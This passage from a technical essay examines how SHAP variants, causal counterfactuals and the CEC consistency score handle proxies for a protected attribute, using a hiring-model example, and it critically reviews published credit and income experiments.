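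Every row satisfies completeness and uses the same model and data. The rows differ in the assumed cause of the correlation and in how credit for it is divided, so no test of the model can settle which row is right.

A man with the same skill and university score also scores 0.14, and marginal SHAP gives him the same explanation as the woman. Conditional SHAP gives him +0.18 for sex and −0.54 for the university, because a university score of −0.6 is typical for a woman but well below average for a man. Heskes and colleagues defend this kind of difference with an example from bicycle rentals. A temperature of 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, so they think forecasts for two such days should have different explanations even if the predicted numbers of rentals are nearly equal. Applied to people, the same reasoning produces explanations that depend on sex even when the scores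 do not.

### What a causal order assumes

Asymmetric Shapley values need only a partial causal order, such as "sex comes before education". Causal Shapley values also require the analyst to decide which of the remaining correlations come from shared causes. Frye, Rowat and Feige want a domain expert to check any causal claim before it is used, since a wrong one would cancel the benefits of asymmetric Shapley values.

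A correct order can still mislead if the model does more than add its inputs together. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, show that a model which multiplies two independent inputs, each averaging zero, can give all the credit to whichever comes last. Suppose a hiring model adds a point for men who attended a research university and subtracts one for men who did not. It does the reverse for women, and half of each sex attended one. The expected score is then zero for both sexes, so knowing only an applicant's sex does not change it. With sex first in the order, the method therefore gives all the credit to the university and none to sex, although sex determines whether attending helps or hurts. This hides the protected attribute the method was meant to expose. Kelen and colleagues prove that models which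 only add up separate effects, as the running example does, avoid many such problems.

Heskes and colleagues found a related instability using a model that returns 1 when two yes-or-no inputs differ and 0 when they agree. If the inputs are independent, each gets a quarter of a point whenever the model returns 1. If the analyst then adds a causal link of zero strength from one input to the other, the asymmetric values change to 0 and one half, even though the model and the data are the same.

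Some causal measures require assumptions beyond a correct causal diagram. Gao and Zhao measure how much the outcome would vary if one cause took a different value and everything unrelated to it stayed the same. If the equation *U* = 0.6*A* + *e* describes how sex affects the university score, their measure attributes about 9.5% of the variation in *f* to sex, 17% to the rest of the university score and 73.5% to skill. But this assumes that *e* would be the same for a given applicant whether that applicant were a man or a woman. Data never show which university a particular woman would have attended as a man, and Gao and Zhao explain that, without further assumptions, data generally determine such quantities only to within a range.

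### Many weak proxies

The university score is easy to notice in a list of two inputs. If the firm replaces it with the fourteen weak proxies of the previous section, each correlated at 0.2 with sex, least squares gives each a weight of about 0.13. For a woman with the average value for women, −0.2, on all fourteen, marginal SHAP attributes about 0.13 × (−0.2) = −0.026 to each proxy. Together the proxies lower her score by 0.37 points, slightly more than the university score did, but the attribution to skill, +0.5, is nineteen times the size of any single proxy's. A summary of her main reasons would list skill and probably nothing else.

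The effect of sex is even harder to see in a real applicant's attributions, since nobody is average on all fourteen inputs. Each proxy's attribution typically varies by about 0.13 from person to person, five times the 0.026 that reflects sex, so a real woman's list would mix small bonuses and small penalties. The pattern would appear only if someone added up the fourteen attributions and averaged the total over many women.

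Conditional SHAP does better here. Suppose the auditor adds sex to the list and the proxies' remaining variation is normally distributed. For the woman with average values, sex then gets about −0.15 and each proxy gets about −0.015. Sex is the second-largest item because learning that she is a woman changes the expected values of all fourteen inputs. Asymmetric Shapley values that put sex first give it the full −0.37.

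The training method also affects how thinly credit is spread. Chen and colleagues compared two common ways of fitting a linear model. The lasso tends to keep a few inputs from a correlated group and drop the rest, while the elastic net spreads weight across the group. In the gene experiment, marginal SHAP identified more of the genes that mattered when the weight was spread. In hiring, spreading could instead make proxies harder to find, because an auditor might notice one strong proxy but would probably miss many weak ones.

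Frye, Rowat and Feige found such spreading in brain recordings of 178 time steps each. Ordinary SHAP values gave substantial credit to steps throughout the recording. When the researchers revealed the steps in time order, the attributions fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because the later steps added little information to what the model already had from the earlier ones.

Correlation can also cause features to be ranked in the wrong order. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports simulations with random forests, which combine many decision trees. When some features were more strongly correlated than others, irrelevant features ranked above those that determined the outcome. That study used an importance score other than SHAP, but *Feature Importance* (2023) finds that Shapley values do not remove the distortion caused by correlation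 either, though they sometimes reduce it.

*General Pitfalls* recommends interpreting dependent features jointly. Adding the fourteen marginal attributions would recover the −0.37, but the auditor must first know which inputs to add. Any two of these proxies have a correlation of only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so a search for clusters of similar inputs would probably not find them. They are related through their link to sex, which the auditor can detect only with data on sex.

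### Do proxies "absorb" the credit?

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard write that proxies "absorb" credit that a causal model would assign to the protected attribute, and that SHAP divides credit between the attribute and its proxies even when the model excludes the attribute. Whether SHAP does so depends on the version used and on whether the model takes the attribute as an input.

If the firm had included sex among the inputs, it would have obtained the model *S* + *A*, which gives the woman 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Marginal SHAP attributes −1 to sex and zero to the university, its proxy. Conditional SHAP gives the university some of the credit because a university score of −0.6 already suggests that the applicant is a woman. If *e* follows a bell curve, revealing the university score first lowers the model's expected score by 0.51. Averaged over both orders, sex gets about −0.75 and the university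 gets about −0.25, even though the model ignores the university.

Under conditional SHAP, a closer proxy for sex would receive more of the credit. An input that matched sex perfectly would receive half, and nine such inputs would leave sex with a tenth. For a model that uses the protected attribute, the survey's claim is therefore correct about conditional SHAP and wrong about marginal SHAP. The survey defines SHAP by conditional expectations, but Janzing and colleagues point out that the standard SHAP software approximates these with marginal ones.

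For the model without sex, *S* + 0.6*U*, an ordinary explanation covers only skill and university. SHAP divides credit between sex and university only if someone adds sex to the feature list and chooses the conditional version of SHAP.

The claim that proxies absorb credit can still hold here if, as Popoola and Sheppard put it, the comparison is with a causal explanation. But the amount absorbed depends on which causal explanation one chooses. The university has absorbed all of the −0.36 if the correct explanation puts sex first, half of it if the correct explanation is the causal Shapley value with sex affecting the university, and none if sex and university merely share a cause. The survey cites *General Pitfalls* for the claim. *General Pitfalls* does support the arithmetic, since it explains that marginal SHAP gives an unused feature zero and that conditional SHAP mixes the effects of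 dependent features.

In the model without sex, credit shifted to the university when the firm removed sex from the inputs and least squares gave the university a weight of 0.6. Marginal SHAP reported that weight correctly, so the word "absorb" also wrongly suggests that the explanation method moved the credit. Switching to marginal SHAP is a remedy only when the model uses sex as an input and conditional SHAP understates its contribution.

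## What counterfactual stability of an explanation requires

The firm's explanation to the applicant lists +0.5 for skill and −0.36 for her university. The explanation is counterfactually stable if she would have received about the same list had she been a man. That depends on what else about her would have been different, and different methods for working this out can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

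### Two definitions and a parallel rule for decisions

In their survey of fairness in explanations, Popoola and Sheppard define the requirement twice. One version compares groups:

P(*E* | *R* = *r*, *A* = *a*) = P(*E* | *R* = *r*, *A* = *b*)

*E* is the explanation and *R* stands for the relevant features, meaning every input except the protected attribute and its proxies. Among people with the same relevant features, men and women must receive the same mix of explanations. The other version concerns one person:

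*E*(*x* | *A* = *a*) ≈ *E*(*x* | *A* = *b*)

Here *x* stands for the person's inputs, which stay the same while the protected attribute changes.

Popoola and Sheppard treat the individual version as a formal statement of the group version, but a model can satisfy the individual version and violate the group version. Suppose an auditor regards the university score as a proxy, which leaves skill as the only relevant feature. Among applicants with a skill of 0.5, the university score's attribution averages −0.36 for women and +0.36 for men, so the model *f* = *S* + 0.6*U* violates the group version. It still satisfies the individual version because its formula does not contain *A*, so changing *A* has no effect.

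The group version also requires the auditor to know the proxies in advance. Nobody has labelled a latent proxy, so it would stay among the relevant features. For example, if *R* includes both skill and university, all applicants with the same relevant features get identical explanations from *f*, and the model passes.

Popoola and Sheppard present their requirement for explanations as the counterpart of counterfactual fairness, a well-known rule for decisions. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. This comparison changes the protected attribute and everything it causes, and holds the rest constant. The individual version of stability, read literally, also holds the attribute's effects constant.

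Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer prices by colour alone, it overcharges that group because it doesn't account for race. If it fits a linear model to both colour and race, the model subtracts the part of the preference for red that comes from race, and the price becomes counterfactually fair.

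### Three ways to change an applicant's sex

An attribute flip changes the woman's recorded sex but leaves her skill at 0.5 and her university score at −0.6. The model's score for her stays at 0.14, and the explanations from marginal SHAP and integrated gradients do not change. Any model that does not take the protected attribute as an input passes this test, as Amazon's tool would have.

A structural counterfactual also changes whatever the protected attribute affects. It needs a causal model, here the equation *U* = 0.6*A* + *e*, and takes three steps:

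1. Work out the applicant's background from what is known about her. Since −0.6 = 0.6 × (−1) + *e*, her *e* is 0.
2. Set *A* to +1.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on *A*. Her university score becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0 = 0.6, and her skill stays at 0.5.

As a man she would score 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86. The university's attribution would be +0.36, so her university would now count in her favour instead of against her. The model fails both counterfactual fairness and counterfactual stability for every applicant, because changing an applicant's sex always moves the university score by 1.2 and the model's score by 0.72.

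Comparing matched pairs of real people does not require causal equations. In their credit paper, Popoola and Sheppard match each applicant with the person in the other group who is closest on a chosen set of merit features. They do not claim that this person is a true causal counterfactual. A merit feature must reflect ability to repay, be lawful to use and not be a strong proxy for the protected trait.

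If the firm counts the university score as merit, the woman's match is a man with a skill of 0.5 and a university score of −0.6. He has the same inputs, so he gets the same explanation and the model passes. If the firm matches on skill alone, the model generally fails, because her match could have any university score and men with her skill average 0.6.

| Comparison (skill is 0.5 throughout) | University score | Model's score | University's attribution |
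|---|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | −0.6 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attribute flip | −0.6 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| Matched pair, university counts as merit | −0.6 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| Matched pair, skill only | 0.6 on average | 0.86 on average | +0.36 on average |
| Structural counterfactual, sex affects university | 0.6 | 0.86 | +0.36 |

The result of the matched-pair test thus depends on whether a university ranking counts as merit, which someone must decide before the test begins. Popoola and Sheppard typically exclude educational institution from the merit features, so the model would probably fail under their rule, but it would pass under the rule of an employer who considers a good university a qualification.

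Matching the woman with a man who has the same university score, −0.6, also causes problems. His *e* is −1.2 and hers is 0, so he is far below average for a man, while she is average for a woman. The supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) makes the general point that two people with the same inputs usually have different backgrounds, so comparing them does not show what would have happened to either.

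Pairs matched on skill alone also differ for reasons unrelated to sex. If *e* follows a bell curve, the university's attributions differ on average by 0.82 between a woman and her male match, and by 0.54 between two women matched in the same way. An auditor needs the second figure to know how much instability to expect when both people are the same sex.

Popoola and Sheppard also require both members of a pair to have the same recorded outcome, so that the two are equally creditworthy. This causes trouble if past decisions were biased. Suppose the firm hired everyone its recruiters rated above zero. The recruiters gave the woman 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and rejected her, but they rejected only men whose skill was −1 or less. Her closest rejected match is therefore a man with a skill of about −1, and the comparison would treat the two as equally qualified.

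*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) combines matching with a causal model. It compares people who resemble the applicant with people in the other group who resemble her structural counterfactual. In the hiring example, it would compare women with university scores near −0.6 to men with scores near 0.6, all with a skill of about 0.5. The people compared are real, but choosing the men still requires the causal equation.

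The attribute flip can also fail a model that is counterfactually fair. Suppose the firm gives applicants credit only for how their university score compares with the average for their own sex:

*g* = *S* + 0.6(*U* − 0.6*A*) = *S* + 0.6*U* − 0.36*A*

Under the causal equation this equals *S* + 0.6*e*, so the woman scores 0.5 and would still score 0.5 if she were a man. But if the auditor changes only *A*, her score falls to 0.5 − 0.36 − 0.36 = −0.22. The flip test passes *f*, which is counterfactually unfair, and fails *g*, which is counterfactually fair.

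Kusner and colleagues built a model like *g* to predict first-year grades, using data on 21,790 American law students. They subtracted the estimated effects of race and sex from college grades and admission test scores, and made predictions from what was left. The typical prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that simply left out race and sex.

### When a stable explanation guarantees a stable score

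Under certain conditions, a stable explanation does guarantee a stable score. The explanation must satisfy completeness and list the attributions at their actual size, and the two cases must share a baseline. Write φᵢ for the attribution of input *i* in the woman's case and φᵢ′ for the same input in her counterpart's. Completeness gives

sum of φᵢ = her score − baseline score

sum of φᵢ′ = counterpart's score − baseline score

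Subtracting the first line from the second removes the baseline:

counterpart's score − her score = sum of (φᵢ′ − φᵢ)

The score cannot change unless at least one attribution changes. For the woman, the whole difference of 0.72 appears in the university's attribution. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove the equivalent result for groups in *Beyond Demographic Parity*: if the distribution of explanations is independent of the protected attribute, so is the distribution of scores.

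The "≈" in the survey's definition requires explanations to be only approximately stable, and the proof needs care in that case. If the attribution of each of *n* inputs changes by at most ε, the score can change by as much as *nε*. When fourteen weak proxies replace the university score, as in the previous section, a structural counterfactual changes each attribution by only about 0.05 but the score by 0.74, so an auditor who ignored attribution changes smaller than 0.1 would pass the model.

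Each of the conditions matters:

- If the firm compares the woman with the average woman and her counterpart with the average man, both explanations list +0.5 for skill and zero for the university. They are identical, although the scores are 0.14 and 0.86.
- If the firm reports only the largest contribution, both people are told "skill".
- If the auditor rescales every list to the same length, attributions of +0.2 and +0.1 become indistinguishable from +0.4 and +0.2, although the second person scored twice as far above the baseline.

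In their credit paper, Popoola and Sheppard require a shared baseline because separate ones can make attributions differ even when the model treats both groups alike. In the hiring example, separate baselines instead hide a real difference. The credit paper rescales attributions, so the guarantee does not hold for its measure. Rescaling also lets the paper include a category of cases with different outcomes but the same reasoning. Without it, that category would contain only people whose scores were just above or just below the cut-off.

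An explanation can change even when the score does not. Under *g*, the woman scores 0.5 and would score the same as a man. Her marginal SHAP values are +0.5 for skill, −0.36 for university and +0.36 for sex, but as a man they would be +0.5, +0.36 and −0.36. If the firm instead entered *U* − 0.6*A* as a single precomputed input, the explanation would show +0.5 for skill and zero for that input in both cases. The scores are the same either way, so whether the explanation is stable depends on how the firm defines its inputs.

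Mougan and colleagues give a group-level example in which a model adds two inputs. The inputs have different distributions in one group, and those distributions are swapped in the other. The model's output has the same distribution in both groups, but the explanations are distributed differently.

Such instability may not always be unfair. In *g*, the attributions change because the firm corrects for the effect of sex on university scores. Someone who accepts that correction has no reason to object to an explanation that shows it.

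### The same data can support opposite verdicts

The structural counterfactual assumed that sex affects university scores. Consider a second account, in which an unrecorded factor *C* is +1 for half of all applicants and −1 for the rest. It determines the protected attribute and also affects the university score:

*A* = *C* and *U* = 0.6*C* + *e*

Since *A* always equals *C*, every combination of *A*, *S* and *U* is as common as before, and least squares returns the same model, *f*. But changing *A* no longer changes *C*, so the university score stays at −0.6, the score at 0.14 and the attribution at −0.36. The model therefore passes under this account, although it fails under the original one.

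Any procedure that uses only the data and the model must return the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. Data on more applicants would not help, because each kind of applicant is as common under one account as under the other.

If the protected attribute is race, the shared cause may lie in the applicant's family. Kusner and colleagues argue that a cause such as the mother's race should itself count as protected. If the mother's race changes along with the applicant's, the university score changes again and the model fails. The right treatment is less obvious for a shared cause that no law protects, such as the parents' home town.

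The way people come to apply can also create such a correlation, even without a shared cause. Suppose men and women attend the same universities, but the firm's advertisements mostly reach men at highly ranked ones and women at others. Sex would then correlate with university score among applicants, even though their sex did not affect where any of them studied.

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that this is a general problem. The usual causal models assume that male applicants, had they been born female, would look just like the actual female applicants. Researchers can expect this in a randomised trial, but it is unlikely among people who chose to apply. In the 1950s, for example, many men who went to college would not have gone had they been women, so they would have had no college grades to compare.

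The same problem could affect the size of the change. If women face greater obstacles to applying, those who apply anyway are probably exceptional, so the applicant would have had a university score above 0.6 as a man. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a disability that halves the hours a person can study. The standard method would treat a successful student with that disability as an average student without it, which seems unfair.

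Software that searches for causal diagrams that fit the data faces the same limit. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) note in *Causal Machine Learning* that diagrams with arrows pointing in opposite directions can imply the same statistical relationships. Common sense rules out some of these diagrams, such as one in which slippery pavements cause rain.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, tested how much such background knowledge affects an audit. They generated 1,000 artificial cases, drew 100 resamples from the training data and collected every possible diagram that their search algorithm returned. Without background knowledge, they obtained 327 diagrams. When they specified that the protected attribute came before the other variables, the number fell to 109, and the counterfactual scores of a logistic regression varied much less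 between diagrams.

When they instead ruled out a direct link from the protected attribute to one of the inputs, the scores varied even less, and the audit found fewer decisions that depended on the attribute. Diagrams can therefore agree because of a strong assumption, and their agreement is not evidence that the assumption is true.

Even knowing the correct diagram may not be enough. Suppose that sex does affect university score and that *e* follows a bell curve, but that the equation is

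*U* = 0.6*A* + *A* × *e*

The data look exactly the same as under *U* = 0.6*A* + *e*, because multiplying a bell curve centred on zero by −1 does not change it. But the two equations can disagree about what an individual's score would have been. Under the original equation, a woman with a university score of 0 has an *e* of 0.6 and would score 1.2 as a man. Under the new one, her *e* is −0.6 and she would still score 0 as a man. The model therefore fails the counterfactual test for her under the original equation but passes it under the new one.

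*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that this difficulty is general whenever the protected attribute acts through other variables. An auditor needs a further assumption to rule out the second equation. Assuming linearity would do so, because the equation multiplies *A* by *e*, and the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that in a linear causal model, knowing the weights is enough to work out any counterfactual. But *Counterfactual Fairness* acknowledges that a causal model's equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data.

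### Which effects of sex should change?

An auditor who knows that sex affects university scores may still consider some of that effect fair. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) describes how to divide the gap between groups into three parts. A direct effect goes straight from the protected attribute to the model's score, an indirect effect passes through other inputs, and a spurious effect comes from a shared cause. In the hiring model, the direct effect is zero. The whole gap of 0.72 is indirect if sex affects university scores, and spurious if the two only share a cause.

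Path-specific counterfactuals let the auditor change only the effects considered unfair. Kusner and colleagues use the Berkeley admissions case, in which women applied to more selective departments. They argue that if the choice of department was up to the applicant, the auditor doesn't need to ask which department a woman would have chosen as a man. The auditor keeps her department fixed and examines the other routes from sex to admission.

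In the hiring example, an auditor who considers the effect of sex on university scores entirely fair would keep the woman's score at −0.6. The test is then just an attribute flip, and the model passes. If the auditor considers the whole effect unfair, the model fails as before.

The effect could also be mixed. Suppose a third of it comes from applicants' own preferences and the rest from biased university admissions. Changing only the unfair part moves the woman's university score by 0.8, from −0.6 to 0.2. Her score as a man would be 0.62 and the university's attribution +0.12, so the model still fails, but by less. For this calculation, the auditor has to know how to divide the effect and defend calling part of it fair. A preference may itself result from discrimination, for instance if women avoid universities where they expect to be treated badly.

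### Can an auditor change someone's race or sex at all?

Some critics think these calculations rest on a misunderstanding of what sex and race are. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that causal diagrams treat sex as a trait that exists on its own and then produces effects, when many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If so, an auditor cannot change a person's sex alone and observe what follows.

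In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem using a résumé that lists Howard University, a historically Black institution. If an experimenter changes the applicant's race from Black to white but keeps the university the same, the meaning of having attended Howard also changes. In their reading, this problem threatens any causal model that lists race and education as separate variables.

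Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to say that race and sex cannot be causes. They regard an imagined change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible even if no one could make them all at once. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes two other positions. VanderWeele and Robinson prefer to ask about factors that someone could change, such as education. The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks a cause need not be something people can change, since the moon affects the tides even though nobody can move it.

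Mossé and colleagues propose that race is a general description of more specific features, much as "red" is of crimson and scarlet. Changing someone's race then means changing some of those features, so the two cannot vary independently. This makes causal claims about race coherent, but the auditor must still decide which features belong to race and which of them to change.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, shows how much that decision can matter. He defines the effect of race as the difference in how one decision-maker would respond to two people. At one extreme, the two people differ only in race. At the other, they also differ in their remaining traits, as the groups typically do. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language political campaigning and asked whether Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate. He found no preference in the first comparison and a clear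 one in the second.

This approach suits scoring models well because an auditor can run any two files through the model without claiming that one person could have been the other. In the hiring model, the gap is zero between files that differ only in sex and averages 0.72 between files typical of each sex. Both numbers are correct. The second avoids much of the objection because the auditor doesn't need to know which university this particular woman would have attended as a man. However, it measures a difference between groups, so it doesn't resolve the woman's question about her own case.

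### Leaving sex as it is

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) keep the protected attribute fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for the same person to get another outcome. In their example, an employer hires anyone who belongs to the majority group or has the right qualifications. Only minority applicants need the qualifications, an unfairness that is apparent without imagining that anyone changes group.

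These are called backtracking counterfactuals. As *Transporting the Past* (2026) explains, they keep all the causal equations and change the person's background to one that would have led to the other result, whereas an ordinary structural counterfactual keeps the background and overrides one of the equations.

Suppose the firm interviews everyone who scores at least 0.5. The woman has a skill of 0.5, so she needs a university score of at least 0. She needs an *e* of at least 0.6 to reach that score, while a man with the same skill needs an *e* of only −0.6. She therefore needs a better background than he does to get an interview, and an auditor can establish this without changing anyone's sex.

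However, both need the same university score. An auditor finds a difference of 1.2 when measuring the model's requirement by *e*, but none when measuring it by *U*. Bynum and colleagues recognise this issue when they ask whether a measure of qualifications also reflects unequal access to resources. Their method avoids the dispute about changing a person's sex, but the auditor still has to decide whether university rankings count as merit.

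*A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that backtracking counterfactuals include ordinary ones as a special case when the background can be worked out exactly from the observed facts, as it can in the hiring example.

### A stable explanation can still hide a proxy

Counterfactual stability concerns only whether an explanation would change, so a stable explanation may reveal nothing. The attribute flip shows this most clearly. When the auditor changes the woman's recorded sex, her explanation stays exactly the same and still presents her university as an ordinary weakness.

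An explanation can be perfectly stable and still contain no information. If the firm told every applicant "we assessed your skills and experience", each applicant and their counterpart would receive the same explanation, which satisfies both of the survey's definitions. Completeness rules out this answer, but it does not require the firm to identify proxies.

Adding the protected attribute to the list does not always help. Mougan and colleagues describe a model that uses one input, which takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The protected attribute is the square of that input, so it is 1 for one group and 4 for the other. The input averages zero within each group, and both marginal and conditional SHAP give the protected attribute no credit, even though people in the second group always get more extreme scores than those in the first.

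The applicant would also learn little from a failed stability test, because she receives one explanation and never sees the one she would have received as a man. An auditor who compares the two can see that the university's attribution changes from −0.36 to +0.36 and investigate that input. The applicant learns about the proxy only if the auditor or the firm tells her.

### Can an audit ever certify stability?

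People can build models that make unfair decisions but have explanations that look fair. Popoola and Sheppard conclude in their survey that post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, are "structurally incapable" of certifying fair reasoning. They argue that any such method gives identical explanations for some fair model and some unfair one, and they call this barrier permanent.

Their proof covers only methods that observe a model's inputs and outputs. For an auditor with no other access, they reasonably conclude that finding no instability does not guarantee that there is none. But some post-hoc methods, such as integrated gradients, also use the model's internal sensitivities, and some auditors can examine the whole model. An auditor who can read the formula *S* + 0.6*U*, and can confirm that the firm uses it, can calculate the explanation for any applicant and any proposed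 counterpart, so the proof does not show that such an auditor must fail.

Full access to the model would still not be enough for the auditor to determine whether the woman's university score would have been different, because that is a question about people rather than the model. The survey raises this problem alongside the limits of black-box access. A firm can ease those limits by granting more access, but answering the causal question requires outside evidence and assumptions that the auditor must defend.

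Popoola and Sheppard also say that readable models, such as scorecards, can satisfy counterfactual stability by design. The hiring model is a two-entry scorecard, but it fails when the university score changes with sex. A readable formula makes the problem easier to find, but the firm still has to fix it.

Under an attribute flip, by contrast, an auditor can easily certify a model by confirming that its inputs exclude sex and anything calculated from it, since every such model passes. The survey's "never" is therefore too strong for the literal wording of its definition, although such a certificate would not show whether the model uses proxies.

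Black-box tests can still provide evidence of a problem. If an auditor finds that some applicants' explanations change under a defensible counterfactual, the model has failed for those applicants, whatever it does for others. Such audits give a lower bound on unfairness, since further testing could reveal more violations but would not remove the ones already found. Popoola and Sheppard call this a lower bound on fairness, which is less accurate.

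## Measured instability in credit and income models

Nobody can observe the explanation a woman would have received as a man, so measuring instability in a real model requires finding or building a counterpart for each person. Three research teams have published scores that do this in different ways. They tested the scores on public data about loans, incomes, bar exams and reoffending, and found that explanations can differ between groups even when predictions are similar. Whether such differences point to a proxy depends on how the researchers chose the counterparts and on how much explanations vary within each group.

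### Counterfactual Explanation Consistency

In their credit paper, Popoola and Sheppard propose a score called Counterfactual Explanation Consistency, or CEC. The calculation for one applicant has five steps:

1. Match the applicant with someone in the other group on recorded outcome and merit features, as described in the previous section.
2. Take as the baseline the average person with the applicant's own group and outcome.
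3. Compute integrated gradients for the applicant and for the match, using that one baseline for both.
4. Rescale each list of attributions to length 1, so that only the proportions between attributions count.
5. Measure the distance between the two rescaled lists and halve it.

Writing *g* and *g*′ for the two lists and |*g*| for the length of a list, the score is

CEC score = ½ × | *g*/|*g*| − *g*′/|*g*′| |

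The score is 0 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0.71 if they are unrelated (at right angles to each other), and 1 if they are exact opposites. A model's score is the average over all applicants.

The paper justifies the shared baseline with an example of two applicants. One earns $60,000 and belongs to a group that averages $50,000, while the other earns $62,000 and belongs to a group that averages $55,000. Measuring each income from its group's average gives differences of $10,000 and $7,000, so the applicant who earns more gets the smaller attribution. Measuring both from the shared baseline of $50,000 gives $10,000 and $12,000, which preserves the $2,000 gap between their incomes.

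Popoola and Sheppard then sort applicants into four "regimes":

- **A:** same prediction as the match, similar explanation
- **B:** same prediction, different explanation
- **C:** different prediction, similar explanation
- **D:** different prediction, different explanation

They call regime B "hidden bias" because a fairness check of predictions alone would miss it. Their example is a lender that approves two similar applicants, one mainly for credit score and income and the other mainly for employment history and collateral.

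The CEC score can also serve as a training penalty. Training then minimises the sum of the prediction error, a penalty for unequal error rates between groups, and the average squared CEC score. Computing integrated gradients at every step makes training about three to five times slower.

### Results on four datasets

Popoola and Sheppard tested the method on three real datasets and one artificial one. German Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants, and Adult is the census dataset of 48,842 Americans mentioned earlier, with a label for whether each earned more than $50,000. The tests on both datasets used gender as the protected attribute. The third dataset contains American mortgage records from 2024, which lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The test on these records compared white with non-white applicants. The artificial dataset has 10,000 cases.

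The table compares an ordinary neural network with one trained with the penalties. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Dataset | CEC score, ordinary | CEC score, penalised | Regime B, ordinary | Regime B, penalised | AUC, ordinary | AUC, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
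| German Credit | 0.559 | 0.208 | 67.9% | 17.1% | 0.735 | 0.693 |
| Adult | 0.478 | 0.083 | 67.8% | 1.0% | 0.907 | 0.876 |
| HMDA | 0.360 | 0.159 | 50.7% | 1.0% | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Artificial | 0.293 | 0.275 | 38.9% | 30.0% | 0.992 | 0.996 |

By this account, about two-thirds of the people in German Credit and Adult got the same prediction as their match, but for different reasons. The penalty sharply reduced that share and lowered AUC by 0.03 or 0.04. The average scores varied little across the five splits of the data, so chance in the choice of test cases does not explain them.

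For HMDA, the paper's text gives the penalised model an average score of 0.26, but its table gives 0.159. The table's figure is more likely to be right, because the table also shows only 1% of applicants in regime B. On the artificial data, an average of 0.275, close to the text's figure, came with 30% in regime B.

The HMDA row also gives the penalised model a mean AUC of 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.078 over five splits. AUC cannot exceed 1, so five values with that mean cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.01. The HMDA results need checking before anyone relies on them.

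Popoola and Sheppard also tested five established fairness methods, none of which lowered the CEC score much. On German Credit, three of them had slightly lower CEC scores than the ordinary network but put about 90% of applicants in regime B, compared with the network's 68%. Popoola and Sheppard explain that these methods made predictions agree more often without changing the explanations, which moved people from regime D to regime B. A larger share in regime B can therefore result from more equal outcomes rather than greater harm.

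One of these methods only adjusts the approval cut-off after training. It does not change the model's underlying score, so it should not change integrated gradients of that score. Yet on the artificial data, the CEC score rose from 0.293 to 0.601 and AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.582. Those changes must come from how the experiment scored and explained the adjusted decisions, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

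### How different are two people of the same sex?

The hiring example shows what a CEC score can pick up. Suppose the woman's match is a man with the same skill and a university score of 0.6. From a baseline of zero, the model *f* = *S* + 0.6*U* gives these attributions:

woman: (0.5, −0.36)

man: (0.5, +0.36)

Each list has length 0.616, and the lists are 0.72 apart, so the CEC score is ½ × 0.72 / 0.616 = 0.58. If the firm interviews everyone who scores above zero, both applicants get an interview, and the pair would probably count as hidden bias.

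If we replace the man with another woman who has a skill of 0.5 and a university score of 0.6, the pair still scores 0.58. Sex is not an input to the model, so her attributions are the same as his. Using the average woman as the baseline, which is closer to what CEC does, lowers the score to 0.46 for both pairs.

The score is still related to sex on average. If *e* follows a bell curve, an applicant with a skill of 0.5 would score about 0.5 on average when matched with someone of the other sex and about 0.3 when matched with someone of her own. Only the difference, about 0.2, reflects sex.

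Popoola and Sheppard match only across groups and report no comparison within a group, so their results do not show how much of the 0.559 on German Credit is related to gender.

They do recognise that matched people differ in their inputs. Their main theorem assumes that the score's sensitivity to each input is about the same everywhere between the baseline and both applicants. Under that assumption,

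difference in attribution = difference in input × sensitivity

The baseline cancels, as the theorem is meant to show, leaving only the difference between the two people's inputs. But the paper defines hidden bias as weighing the same input differently for different groups, and the assumption of equal sensitivities rules that out. In the hiring example, the sensitivities are exactly equal, so the whole gap of 0.72 in the university's attribution is the gap of 1.2 in university scores times the weight of 0.6.

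Conversely, the paper proves that a model that weighs an input differently for two people will almost always give them a CEC score above zero. But a score above zero is not evidence of unequal weighting, because unequal inputs have the same effect.

Popoola and Sheppard reply that good matching keeps this effect small. However, they match only on the merit features, so the other inputs can differ freely. For German Credit, they list seven of the 20 features for matching, including the loan's size and duration but not the applicant's checking account, savings or credit history. For Adult, they don't match on education because they regard it as a possible proxy for gender. A woman with a degree can therefore be matched with someone without one, and if the model uses education, the explanations of their predictions will tend to differ.

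### The artificial data as a check

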